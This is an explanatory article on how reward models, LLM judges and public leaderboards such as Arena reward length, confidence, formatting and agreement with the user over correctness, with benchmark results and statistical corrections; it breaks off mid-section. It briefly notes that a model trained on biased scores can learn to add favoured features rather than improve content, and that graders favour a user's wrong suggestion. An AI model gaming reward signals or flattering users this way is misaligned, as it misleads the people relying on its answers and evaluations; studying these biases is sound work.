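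A real reward model also scores content, and the bonus shrinks where content explains people's choices. Some of the longer answers, for example, were presumably better because they were more complete. But when an error is hard to see, like the one wrong word about Schrödinger's cat, the content scores are nearly equal and the bonus decides which answer scores higher. Because the bonus always favors the same feature, a 60% tilt in the training data can determine far more than 60% of close comparisons. Consistent with this, on the rewritten pairs, the features that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's preferences and +0.36 with the reward model's. A language model trained on such scores can learn to add the feature instead of improving the content.

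### Length and hedging in five reward models

Developers have known about length bias for years, and some now select their training data to remove it. In *One Bias After Another*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether this had worked. They used three models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one from OpenAssistant built on the language model DeBERTa. Skywork-Llama-8B led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time.

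The length test used school mathematics problems from GSM8K, each solved 100 times by a small Llama model. For each problem, the test paired one correct solution (171 words on average) with one wrong solution (184 words). The same Llama model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. The reward model had to score the correct solution above the wrong one, first with the short version and then with the long one. A reward model unaffected by length would do equally well both times.

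The last column comes from a separate test of hedging, described below. It shows how many percentage points accuracy fell when the correct answer began with an expression of doubt.

| Reward model | Accuracy, short correct answer | Accuracy, long correct answer | Fall when correct answer is hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 |
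| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones when the two were about equally long. Its 83.7% accuracy when the correct solutions were long reflects length alone, and a developer who tested it only on those pairs would have thought it was a good grader. The four newer models had the opposite bias. AllenAI-Llama-8B scored the short wrong solution higher in 44% of pairs once the correct one was long, up from 19%. A grader can reasonably mark down padding, but it should still score a padded correct solution above a wrong one.

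A simple correlation would not have shown this. On the varied answers in RewardBench 2, all four newer models gave higher scores to longer answers on average, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. But longer answers in that collection may also be better, so only the test with fixed content shows the effect of length by itself.

For the hedging test, Fein and colleagues compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". They argue that a sound reward model should rank the four possible answers in this order, where ties are allowed:

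correct and direct ≥ correct and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct

The last step is debatable, since a stock phrase of doubt tells the reader little. There is a stronger case for scoring a hedged correct answer above a wrong answer stated directly.

All five models scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones overall, though AllenAI-Llama-8B favoured the hedged ones on one of the four question sets. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was direct, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points. On multiple-choice mathematics, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged correct answer above the direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time. An evaluation that relied on this model would penalise a system for hedging, even when its answer was correct.

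### Removing a direction from the activations

Fein and colleagues also tried to repair the models without retraining them. A reward model turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, h, its internal activation at the last token, and computes the score from that list. To find where length sits in h, the researchers averaged the activations for long correct solutions, averaged those for short correct solutions, and subtracted one from the other. Scaled to length one, the difference is a direction p. Before computing a score, they removed whatever part of h lies along p:

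h_new = h − (p·h)p

Two answers that differ only along p then get the same score. The method needs a few hundred contrasting examples and little computation.

AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy with long correct solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, and its accuracy with short ones stayed at about 81%. This recovery suggests that length was the main problem, rather than any mistakes the rewriting might have introduced into the long solutions. DeBERTa's accuracy fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, roughly chance, because it had relied on little besides length. Removing a hedging direction cut the average penalty for hedged correct answers to less than two points in every model, and DeBERTa ended up slightly favouring them. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 hardly changed, from 70.1% before the repairs to 69.3% after the length repair.

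The repair fails when the unwanted feature shares a direction with something useful. In one test, Fein and colleagues added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured how well the level a model preferred correlated with the answer's correctness. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the correlation was 0.35. Removing the confidence directions completely lowered it to 0.13, while removing half of them left it unchanged. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, complete removal doubled the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. The strength of the removal therefore has to be tuned separately for each model.

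Agreement with the user was even harder to correct. The five models favoured a wrong answer suggested by the user between 24% and 63% of the time, even on questions they could otherwise rank correctly. Removing an agreement direction from AllenAI-Llama-8B raised this rate from 76% to 89% on multiple-choice mathematics. It also reduced how often the model accepted a correct suggestion, from 96% to 28%.

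The method requires access to the model's activations, so it does not work for a judge that a developer can reach only through a company's interface. With such a judge, the developer can run the same tests but has to change the prompt, the inputs or the judge.

### Plain correct answers against polished wrong ones

RM-Bench applies the four-cell idea on a larger scale, with 1,327 prompts covering chat, safety, mathematics and code. Each prompt has a correct and a wrong answer, both written in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Pairing every correct version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons, which the benchmark averages into three scores. The correct answer has the richer style in Easy pairs, the styles match in Normal pairs, and the wrong answer has the richer style in Hard pairs. A Hard score below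 50% means that the grader prefers the wrong answer in most of those pairs. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, also adjusts its rankings for length and Markdown formatting.

The grader in the first row below was the overall leader in 2024. The FsfairX rows come from *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026), the Gemma rows from Wang and colleagues, and the last row from *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026).

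| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| FsfairX | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| FsfairX with a fixed length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% |
| FsfairX with estimated length effect removed | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, retrained on reweighted pairs | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% |
| BR-RM-Qwen-8B | 91.7% | 87.3% | 76.1% |

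The Hard score is informative only alongside the Easy score. Subtracting the estimated effect of length raised FsfairX's Hard score by 30 points, more than any other repair here, but lowered its Easy score by almost as much. The model had started to give plainer answers higher scores, as the newer models did in the mathematics test. Its Normal score, which best reflects whether it can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, fell slightly.

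Wang and colleagues changed the training data instead. They estimated how giving more weight to each training pair would change the model's errors on Easy and Hard pairs, then retrained it with weights that should make it worse on Easy pairs and better on Hard ones. Retraining had both effects. Overall accuracy stayed about the same, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 1.4 points. Because they set the weights using RM-Bench itself, the gain may be smaller on other material. BR-RM-Qwen-8B is the only model in the table with high scores in all three columns. It also leads the others by at least ten points on Normal pairs, so much of its advantage on Hard pairs probably comes from being better at recognising errors.

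Not every reward model has made that progress. In *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), five models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters averaged 52.5% on Hard pairs, barely better than guessing. The researchers raised the average to 60.8% by editing the final layer. They chose which features to correct by how strongly each one affected the scores on a given dataset.

Correcting a grader's scores on one example is little evidence that it has stopped rewarding presentation. Shinoda and colleagues show that FsfairX scores a long, formatted explanation of autumn leaves, which includes an invented "autumn hormone", just above a short correct one. When they set fewer than 2% of the model's neurons to typical values, the short explanation scores higher. But across RM-Bench, the same change slightly lowered FsfairX's Hard score, to 49.0%.

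RM-Bench also doesn't test presentation alone, because its formatted answers contain more information than its short ones. GPT-4o made the short answers by summarising the detailed ones, and in the chat section the short answers average 40 tokens while the formatted ones average more than 400. A grader that prefers a formatted answer containing an error may be rewarding the extra detail, although it is still overlooking the error.

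### LLM judges

Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, covers both LLM judges and reward models. The researchers started with pairs of answers that people had ranked. For features such as length and confidence, they used a language model to weaken the feature in the better answer and strengthen it in the worse one. A stronger model then rejudged the pairs, and the researchers dropped any in which the better answer no longer won.

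They counted only pairs that a judge had ranked correctly before the rewrite, and measured the share it ranked incorrectly afterward. This excludes errors the judge was already making. The table gives that share for three features and for all features combined. The combined figure covers twelve features for LLM judges and nine for reward models, which evaluate one answer at a time and so can't be affected by features such as answer order.

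| Grader | Accuracy before rewriting | Length | Formatting | Assertive tone | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.1% | 66.0% | 41.1% | 35.3% | 35.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9% | 11.2% | 22.1% | 5.9% | 10.2% |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 30.5% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.8% | 41.2% | 22.4% | 17.7% | 22.2% |
| Prometheus 7B v2.0 | 66.1% | 51.2% | 53.2% | 68.4% | 42.4% |
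| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 83.0% | 15.5% | 20.4% | 6.3% | 11.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 83.1% | 38.2% | 35.2% | 20.7% | 23.3% |

The models in the last two rows have nearly the same accuracy before the rewrite, but one loses twice as many correct verdicts as the other. A developer comparing them on ordinary accuracy would have no reason to prefer the steadier one. Prometheus, a model trained specifically to grade, did worse than the general-purpose judges. These graders date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates for current frontier models may be lower.

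Not every changed verdict is a sign of bias. Across all the features, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong but also 291 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell only from 83.9% to 81.8%. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 1,087 verdicts for the worse and 118 for the better, and its accuracy fell from 69.1% to 47.6%. A developer who repeats the test should count changes in both directions and include pairs that the rewriter has reworded without adding a feature, to see how many verdicts change anyway.

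Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, which Fein and colleagues call AllenAI-Llama-8B, marked down long correct solutions more than any other model in their mathematics test. But on JudgeBiasBench's general prompts, it lost 38% of its correct verdicts when the worse answer became longer. The two tests were built differently, and shortening the better answer may have removed some of its content. Still, one grader can apparently reward length on one task and penalise it on another. A length correction fitted to one task could make the grader worse on a different one, so the test should use the kind of answers that the pipeline will grade.

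### Text that resembles the judge's own

A judge may also favour a style because it resembles the judge's own. The previous section described two signs of this: o4-mini's extra marks for proofs by OpenAI's models, and the extra passes that judges gave their own wrong answers. The effect is hard to measure because a judge's high rating of its own work might be deserved.

Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GPBAM*, estimated how much LLM judges favor their own opinions by comparing the judges with one another. Their benchmark has 81 practice cases for the German state law examination. A model reads the facts of a case and writes a full legal opinion, which three LLM judges mark out of 100 against a reference solution. The published score is the median of the three marks. All three judges also wrote opinions as contestants. For each judge, the researchers measured how much higher it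 rated its own opinions than other opinions that the remaining two judges rated equally good.

Correcting for this lowered the three judges' own scores by 2.72, 2.35 and 1.60 points. For other models from the same companies, the correction never exceeded 0.62 points. The ranking of the 32 models stayed the same, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash's lead over the next model shrank from 2.29 points to 0.19. These figures understate how much a single judge can affect a score, since taking the median limits each judge's influence. GPT-oss-120b gave its own opinions an average of 36.3, while the other two judges gave them 30.7 and 21.5. The method also cannot detect a style that all three judges like.

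Fein and colleagues looked for a similar effect in reward models. They used ten language models to measure how closely each of 4,800 answers resembled each model's writing compared with the others', and correlated this with the reward. All five reward models gave the highest scores to text resembling that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37, although none of them was built on it. The reward model built on Qwen3-0.6B gave slightly lower scores to text that resembled Qwen3-0.6B's. So these reward models favour certain styles, but not necessarily those of the models they were built on. The comparison didn't control for quality, so answers in the favoured style may have been better.

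The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a different company than any of the systems it compares. Where that isn't possible, the developer can have a second judge score a sample and check whether the first gives unusually high scores to systems from its own company.

### Submit answers whose score is already known

Submitting a few answers whose proper score is obvious takes less work than testing with rewritten answers. Zubaer and colleagues submitted three for each of their 81 cases. The first was the reference solution, which should get full marks. The second was the reference solution to a different case, written by an expert in correct legal form and full of statutes, but answering the wrong question. The third only repeated the facts of the case. The median scores were 100, 0 and 0.

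Each control can expose a different fault. If the model solution scores poorly, the prompt or the scale is faulty, and good systems will look worse than they are. If another case's solution scores well, the grader is rewarding the look of a legal opinion. If a restatement of the facts scores well, the grader is rewarding relevant vocabulary. E-rater failed a control of this kind when Perelman fed it gibberish essays. The method works for any grader, including reward models and hosted judges, and needs no labels beyond the reference solutions.

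Zubaer and colleagues acknowledge that the controls are easy to pass. Their judges had the correct solution in front of them, so they could recognize a solution to a different case without knowing any law. The controls also test only the ends of the scale, while the real contestants scored between 5 and 76. For the highest-scoring contestant, Claude Opus 5, the judges' average marks differed by as much as 20 points.

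A developer can make the controls harder by altering the model solution. One version keeps its structure and style but reverses a conclusion or names the wrong rule. Another keeps the legal content but removes the headings and confident phrasing. If the grader takes more marks off the second version than the first, it is mostly scoring presentation.

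## Read a leaderboard built on preferences

On a preference leaderboard, the public grades the answers. Outsiders can't easily run the previous section's tests on these voters, because they don't control which answers the voters see. They have to infer what voters reward from the published scores and from studies of released votes.

The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. The research organisation LMSYS ran it at first, and its operators have since published under the names LMArena and Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how voting works. A visitor types a prompt, and the site chooses two models to answer side by side as Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation before choosing one of four options: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The models' names appear only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*,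 votes cast with the names showing don't count towards the ranking. Hiding the names stops voters from favouring a famous one, but nobody has to check whether either answer is true.

### From votes to ratings

Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking competitors by paired comparisons. Each model gets one rating, R, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often voters will prefer one model to the other:

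P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

A program finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. It converts the difference between two models' ratings into a probability of winning. Apart from the scale, it does this with the same function σ that reward models use in training, but with one number for each model instead of one for each answer. A model with a 400-point lead has ten-to-one odds of winning a vote.

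In a 2026 snapshot of Arena's text leaderboard, Claude Fable 5 had 1506 points, GLM-5.3 Flash had 1475 and a small Qwen3 model had 1382. With a 31-point lead, Claude's predicted share of the votes against GLM is 1/(1 + 10^(−31/400)) = 1/(1 + 0.837) = 0.54, so GLM should win almost half. Claude's 124-point lead over Qwen3 gives 0.67, so even the small model should win about a third of the votes against Claude.

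The ratings are relative. Adding 100 points to every model's rating would leave all the predictions unchanged, so a high rating doesn't show that a model is usually right. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fits its own ratings by Arena's method and counts "both are bad" as half a win for each model, the same as a tie. Two useless answers therefore affect the ratings in the same way as two equally good ones.

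### How often voters reward errors

Many votes involve no factual claims. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) examined 50 conversations from a preference study and found that most were about recommendations, feelings, or general political and moral questions. Only 12 responses contained factual claims, and 9 of those had at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book title by a real author. Two users picked the option with the most mistakes. Another, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it invented something. The sample is much too small to estimate a rate, but it suggests that catching an error depends on what the voter already knows.

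*Search Arena* (2025), which collected over 12,000 votes comparing answers from models with web search, explicitly does not treat the preferred answer as the correct one. Three experts judged 100 of these comparisons again and, excluding ties, agreed with the voters 68% of the time. Random voting would give 50%, so the voters were evidently not choosing at random. But agreement with an expert's choice is a weaker test than agreement with a known answer.

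Huang and colleagues compared benchmark scores with blind human votes for ten chat models, each trained by an AI agent from the same starting point. Benchmark progress and human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.73. The model with the best score on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition with an answer key, came eighth in the votes, though the voters may have asked few mathematical questions. WildBench, where an LLM judge marks chat answers, matched the votes best, with a correlation of 0.95. The judge and the voters would also agree closely if they liked the same style, so this is not independent evidence that either one recognises good content.

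In the same study, the longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar pattern on a rival leaderboard, where an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its opponent won 20% of the time and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%.

### Style control

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* explains an adjustment for this, introduced in August 2024. The method estimates how much of a model's success is associated with the length and formatting of its answers and excludes that part from the model's rating.

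The calculation starts by counting four features of each answer: its length in tokens, and its numbers of Markdown headers, bold passages and lists. For each feature, it divides the difference between the two answers by their sum:

(feature_A − feature_B)/(feature_A + feature_B)

Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02 on this scale, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The program then rescales each result so that the four features are comparable, and adds them to the Bradley-Terry formula:

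P(A preferred to B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here β is a model's strength, each z is the rescaled difference in one feature, and each γ is that feature's weight. Arena converts β into rating points. The program estimates the strengths and weights together from the votes. It can separate them because a model's answers vary in these features. If a model wins more often when its answer is longer than usual, the regression attributes the extra wins to length. The adjusted ranking uses only β, so it compares the models as if their answers had the same style.

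The idea came from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. Its developers had already used a regression to remove the effect of length from the judge's preferences. The regression puts the length difference through a function that flattens out, so a very large difference counts for little more than a large one.

Length had by far the largest weight in the 2024 votes, at 0.249. An answer one standard deviation longer than its opponent had e^0.249 = 1.28 times the odds of winning, which would raise its chance of winning an otherwise even match from 50% to 56%. Lists, headers and bold text had weights of 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the weight for lists rose to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain lists, so each weight depends on which other features the regression includes.

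The ranking changed considerably, both overall and on a set of harder prompts. Models whose margins of error overlap can share a rank.

| Model | All prompts, before | All prompts, after | Hard prompts, before | Hard prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |
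| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added each answer's emoji count and tone to the regression. A language model sorted answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. With the new features included, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose. Emoji count had almost no weight of its own.

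The tone labels don't measure correctness, as LMArena's own examples show. The response labeled "very negative" correctly tells a user that nobody has ever transported Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge. The response labeled "negative" gets a riddle wrong, saying that a girl has seven sisters when she has one.

Style control became the default view of Arena's leaderboard in May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without it, but the default can differ between boards. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the search leaderboard went back to plain Bradley-Terry in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there. Anyone quoting a rank should therefore check which version it comes from.

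The feature weights also differ between groups of voters. Huang and colleagues estimated a weight of 0.294 for list items in their first round of voting, over nine times Arena's 2024 figure. With only 795 votes, the margin of error is wide, but even its lower end is above Arena's figure.

### Bold text in 137,293 French votes

A later study, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), tested a wider range of features on 137,293 French-language votes that picked a winner on Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. The researchers reconstructed the text each voter could see when voting, then compared the raw ranking of 116 models with rankings adjusted for different sets of features.

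When the analysis controlled only for formatting, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its opponent had 20.4% higher odds of winning. Adding controls for length, readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary, using the same votes, reduced the figure to 11.0%. In an otherwise even match, that is a change from about 55% of the votes to 53%. Nearly half of the apparent preference for bold text was therefore associated with the other features. The remaining 11% is also an association, and doesn't show that adding bold text to an answer would win it more votes.

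The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by ten ranks or more. The open model gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and GPT-5.3 rose 43. Yet the extra features barely helped predict individual votes, raising the regression's accuracy from 63.5% with formatting alone to 64.2% with everything included. Small effects can presumably move a model so far because many models have nearly the same rating.

The shift looks even larger on Compar:IA's live leaderboard, which uses a different set of votes. In July 2026, switching on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that expecting GPT-5.3 to be better is not independent evidence that style control improved the ranking, so they compared the rankings with benchmarks that don't use votes.

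Adjusting the rankings did not demonstrably improve their match with the benchmarks. The broadest comparison was with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests and covered 38 of the models. Its rank correlation with the raw ranking was 0.717. Controlling for formatting lowered this to 0.703, and the full adjustment lowered it to 0.635. Controlling for formatting also lowered the correlation on the six other benchmarks, though none of the differences was large enough to rule out chance. The index didn't cover GPT-5.3 or that version of Mistral Medium, so this comparison can't show whether their large moves were justified.

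### Why removing style does not check the truth

Imagine 100 battles between two models. Model A is right and B wrong in 20 of them, B is right and A wrong in 10, and in the other 70 their answers are equally accurate. Voters notice the error in only 30% of the battles where only one answer is wrong. When they notice it, they choose the correct answer, which gives A six votes and B three. In the remaining 91 battles, they choose B 60% of the time because they like its formatting.

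The first row of the table gives the result. In the second, formatting has no effect, so the 91 battles split evenly. In the third, voters also notice every error.

| | Votes for A | Votes for B | A's rating minus B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters miss most errors and prefer B's style | 42.4 | 57.6 | −53 |
| Style removed | 51.5 | 48.5 | +10 |
| Style removed and every error noticed | 55 | 45 | +35 |

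Controlling for style puts the more accurate model ahead, but by less than a third of the lead it would have if voters had noticed every error. Errors that no voter noticed don't affect the votes, so adjusting the votes can't correct for them. If both models wrote in the same style, style control would change nothing, and voters would still miss 70% of the errors.

The example also assumes that B's formatting adds nothing of value, but a longer answer may win because it is more complete. LMSYS points to reasoning questions, where working through the steps makes an answer longer and can also make it more accurate. The Compar:IA votes fit this explanation in part. Among shorter answers, one standard deviation of extra length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning, but among longer ones with only 6.3%. We would expect this drop if voters stopped caring about length once an answer was complete,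 but not if they simply liked longer answers.

Scale AI's adjustment shows how much a model's rank can depend on what counts as style. Voters on its leaderboard tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, so Scale AI included loading time among its controls. That control alone moved the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before answering from second place to seventh. Some voters may have mistaken a slow answer for a thoughtful one, but the extra seconds also gave the model time to reason, and the reasoning versions of Claude won more often on difficult prompts. If the extra time improved the model's answers, the adjustment penalises it for that improvement.

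Votes alone can't separate these explanations. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend showing voters the same content with different formatting, which is the fixed-content test from the previous section with people as graders. They suggest that an arena publish the raw and adjusted rankings side by side until it does this. A large gap between a model's two ranks shows that its position depends on how the ranking treats style, but not which rank is fairer.

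### The disputes over Arena

Surge AI argues that Arena rewards appearance over accuracy. Its staff reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one battle, the winning answer said that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The losing answer had pointed out that they differ, and their areas are in fact about 64 and 117 square inches. In another battle, the winning answer said that Dorothy speaks a line in *The Wizard of Oz* when she first sees the Emerald City, while the losing answer correctly placed it at her arrival in Oz.

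These are real errors that voters rewarded, but the 52% is harder to interpret. Many prompts have no single right answer, so disagreeing with a vote doesn't make it wrong. Surge AI also has something to gain, since public benchmarks help it sell data and evaluation products, according to Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model*. Arena has a commercial interest too, because it sells evaluations to the companies whose models it ranks.

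Carelessness can't be the whole explanation, although Surge AI blames voters who skim for two seconds and click. Huang and colleagues counted a vote only if the voter had had time to read both answers, and their voters passed 100 of 102 checks in which one answer was off-topic. The longer answer still won 72% of the time. An off-topic answer is much easier to notice than a misplaced film quotation. Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns, which should catch random clicking but won't catch someone who reads both answers carefully and believes the wrong one.

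The critics' best-known case is the experimental Llama 4 Maverick. Meta entered a different version of the model from the one it released to the public. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made clear that it had customised this version for human preference. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the public version to the leaderboard and changed its rules. This is the same model that fell on the leaderboard when LMArena controlled for tone.

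*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticized private testing more broadly. Companies could enter several unreleased variants, see how each did and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. This practice can inflate a score even if the variants are equally good. Suppose 27 identical models each get a score with a margin of error of 20 points either way. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average, by luck alone.

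LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed the size of this effect and several other claims. By its analysis, 50 private tests would raise a score by about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the advantage would shrink towards zero as new votes came in. LMArena said any company could enter as many variants as the site had room for. It put the share of open models on the leaderboard at 40.9%, compared with the critics' count of 8.8%. The critics had also reported a 112% performance gain from training on Arena data, but LMArena pointed out that the experiment used Arena-Hard, a 500-prompt benchmark scored by an LLM judge rather than by human votes.

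Since September 2025, Arena has put a "preliminary" tag on any model it tested anonymously before release, until enough new votes arrive. New votes can correct a score that was high by luck, but not one that was high because voters liked the model's style, since new voters will probably like the same chatty variant. In its reply, LMArena defends private testing as a way for companies to find their best model, but "best" on this leaderboard means the model that voters prefer.

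### Arena's own fact check

In July 2026, Arena began checking whether answers are factually accurate. It takes a random sample of battles, extracts the individual claims from both answers, and keeps those that can be confirmed or refuted on the web, such as the age of the US president. Search agents then estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison, and a bigger gap counts as a stronger win. If only one answer makes checkable claims, that answer ties when its claims are true on the whole and loses when they are false.

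Arena then fits one set of ratings to the votes and the factual comparisons together, weighting the latter at 25%. Readers have to switch this version on. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) confirms that the standard leaderboard ranks on preference alone.

The check covered more than two million claims, including those from about 130,000 battles on the text leaderboard. Answers there contained five checkable claims on average, and 87% of the claims were true. If errors were independent, an answer with five claims would have about a 50% chance (0.87⁵) of containing no false ones. Errors probably cluster in some answers, so the share with no false claims should be higher, but false claims are still common enough for voters to encounter them often.

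Preference and factual accuracy were only weakly correlated across models. Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as Arena gave factual accuracy more weight. OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models held steady or gained, Claude and Gemini models held steady or fell, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 fell sharply. This is the largest available comparison of votes with factual accuracy, but automated verifiers judged the accuracy, and they can also make mistakes.

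Two weeks later, according to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), Arena launched AutoEvals, which ranks models with reward models trained on past Arena votes. A reward model can't learn from those votes to penalise errors that the voters missed.

Padding can also raise the factual score, because the score averages over claims without weighing their importance. An answer with one false claim and four true ones has an average of 0.80. Adding fifteen true but trivial remarks raises this to 0.95, even if the false claim was the answer to the user's question.

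## Calculate the error and correct it with a labelled sample

A developer who knows how often a grader makes each kind of mistake can calculate how far off its scores are and correct them. This takes a sample of answers that people have labelled correct or wrong, and the grader still marks the rest.

### From true accuracy to the reported score

A grader passes some correct answers and some wrong ones, as in the earlier example of the plain and polished systems. If a model's true accuracy is θ, its average score is therefore

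score = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × false-positive rate

In an invented example, the judge passes 95% of the correct answers from both Model A and Model B, but it passes 20% of A's wrong answers and 45% of B's because B writes more fluently.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Correct answers passed | 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57 | 0.50 × 0.95 = 0.475 |
| Wrong answers passed | 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08 | 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.225 |
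| Reported score | 0.65 | 0.70 |

A is ten points more accurate than B but scores five points lower. Grading more answers wouldn't help, since these are the scores a very large test would give.

A score can also be too low. With A's error rates, the score would be exactly right for a model with 80% accuracy, because the judge would wrongly pass 4% of answers and wrongly fail another 4%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that scores are too high when accuracy is below this balance point and too low when it is above. With B's error rates, the balance point is 90%, so a fluent model's score is inflated unless the model is very accurate.

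Even a highly accurate judge can rank models wrongly. Suppose a judge grades 95% of each model's answers correctly. All of its errors could be false passes for one model and false failures for another, raising one score by five points and lowering the other by five. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, conclude that such a judge can be trusted to rank two models only if they are more than ten points apart. Leading models often differ by a few points at most, so a judge would have to be right more than 99% of the time for its accuracy alone to make its ranking of them trustworthy.

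### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Solving the formula for θ gives

θ = (score − false-positive rate)/(sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges. The judge marks every answer, and people label a sample. The developer measures the judge's two error rates on that sample and puts them into the formula. For A, this gives (0.65 − 0.20)/(0.95 − 0.20) = 0.60. For B, it gives (0.70 − 0.45)/(0.95 − 0.45) = 0.50.

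Subtracting the false-positive rate removes the score a model would get if all its answers were wrong. Dividing by the denominator, Youden's J, rescales the remainder to run from 0 to 1.

To label fewer answers, a developer might pool the two models' labelled answers and calculate one false-positive rate. If the pool contains the same number of wrong answers from each model, that rate is 0.325. A's corrected accuracy is then (0.65 − 0.325)/0.625 = 0.52, and B's is (0.70 − 0.325)/0.625 = 0.60. The order is still wrong, and B's false lead has grown from five points to eight. Correcting both scores with the same error rates can't reverse their order as long as J is positive, because the formula subtracts the same number from both scores and divides both by the same J.

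Another shortcut is to label only the older model's answers and reuse the evaluator's error rates on those answers for each new model. If A is the older model, this gives B a corrected accuracy of (0.70 − 0.20)/0.75 = 0.67, but B's true accuracy is 0.50.

If the judge has the same error rates for every model, and passes correct answers more often than wrong ones, the raw pass-or-fail scores put the models in the right order. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*. They also prove that on scales with three or more levels, the order of some models stays undetermined however many answers the judge scores, unless the developer has labels or makes further assumptions. Even with pass-or-fail scores, the developer needs labels for each model to find out whether the error rates are the same.

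### What the correction costs in precision

A labelled sample gives only an estimate of the judge's error rates. If B's false-positive rate comes from 100 wrong answers, its standard error is √(0.45 × 0.55/100), or about 0.05. Each point of error in that rate moves the corrected accuracy by (1 − θ)/J points. For B this is 0.5/0.5 = 1, so the corrected accuracy is also uncertain by about 0.05. If the sample gave a rate of 0.50 instead of 0.45, B's corrected accuracy would be 0.44. For A, the same number of labels adds an uncertainty of only about 0.02, because A has fewer wrong answers and the judge is better at telling them from correct ones.

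The judge's score and its sensitivity are also estimates. Lee and colleagues combine the three sources of error:

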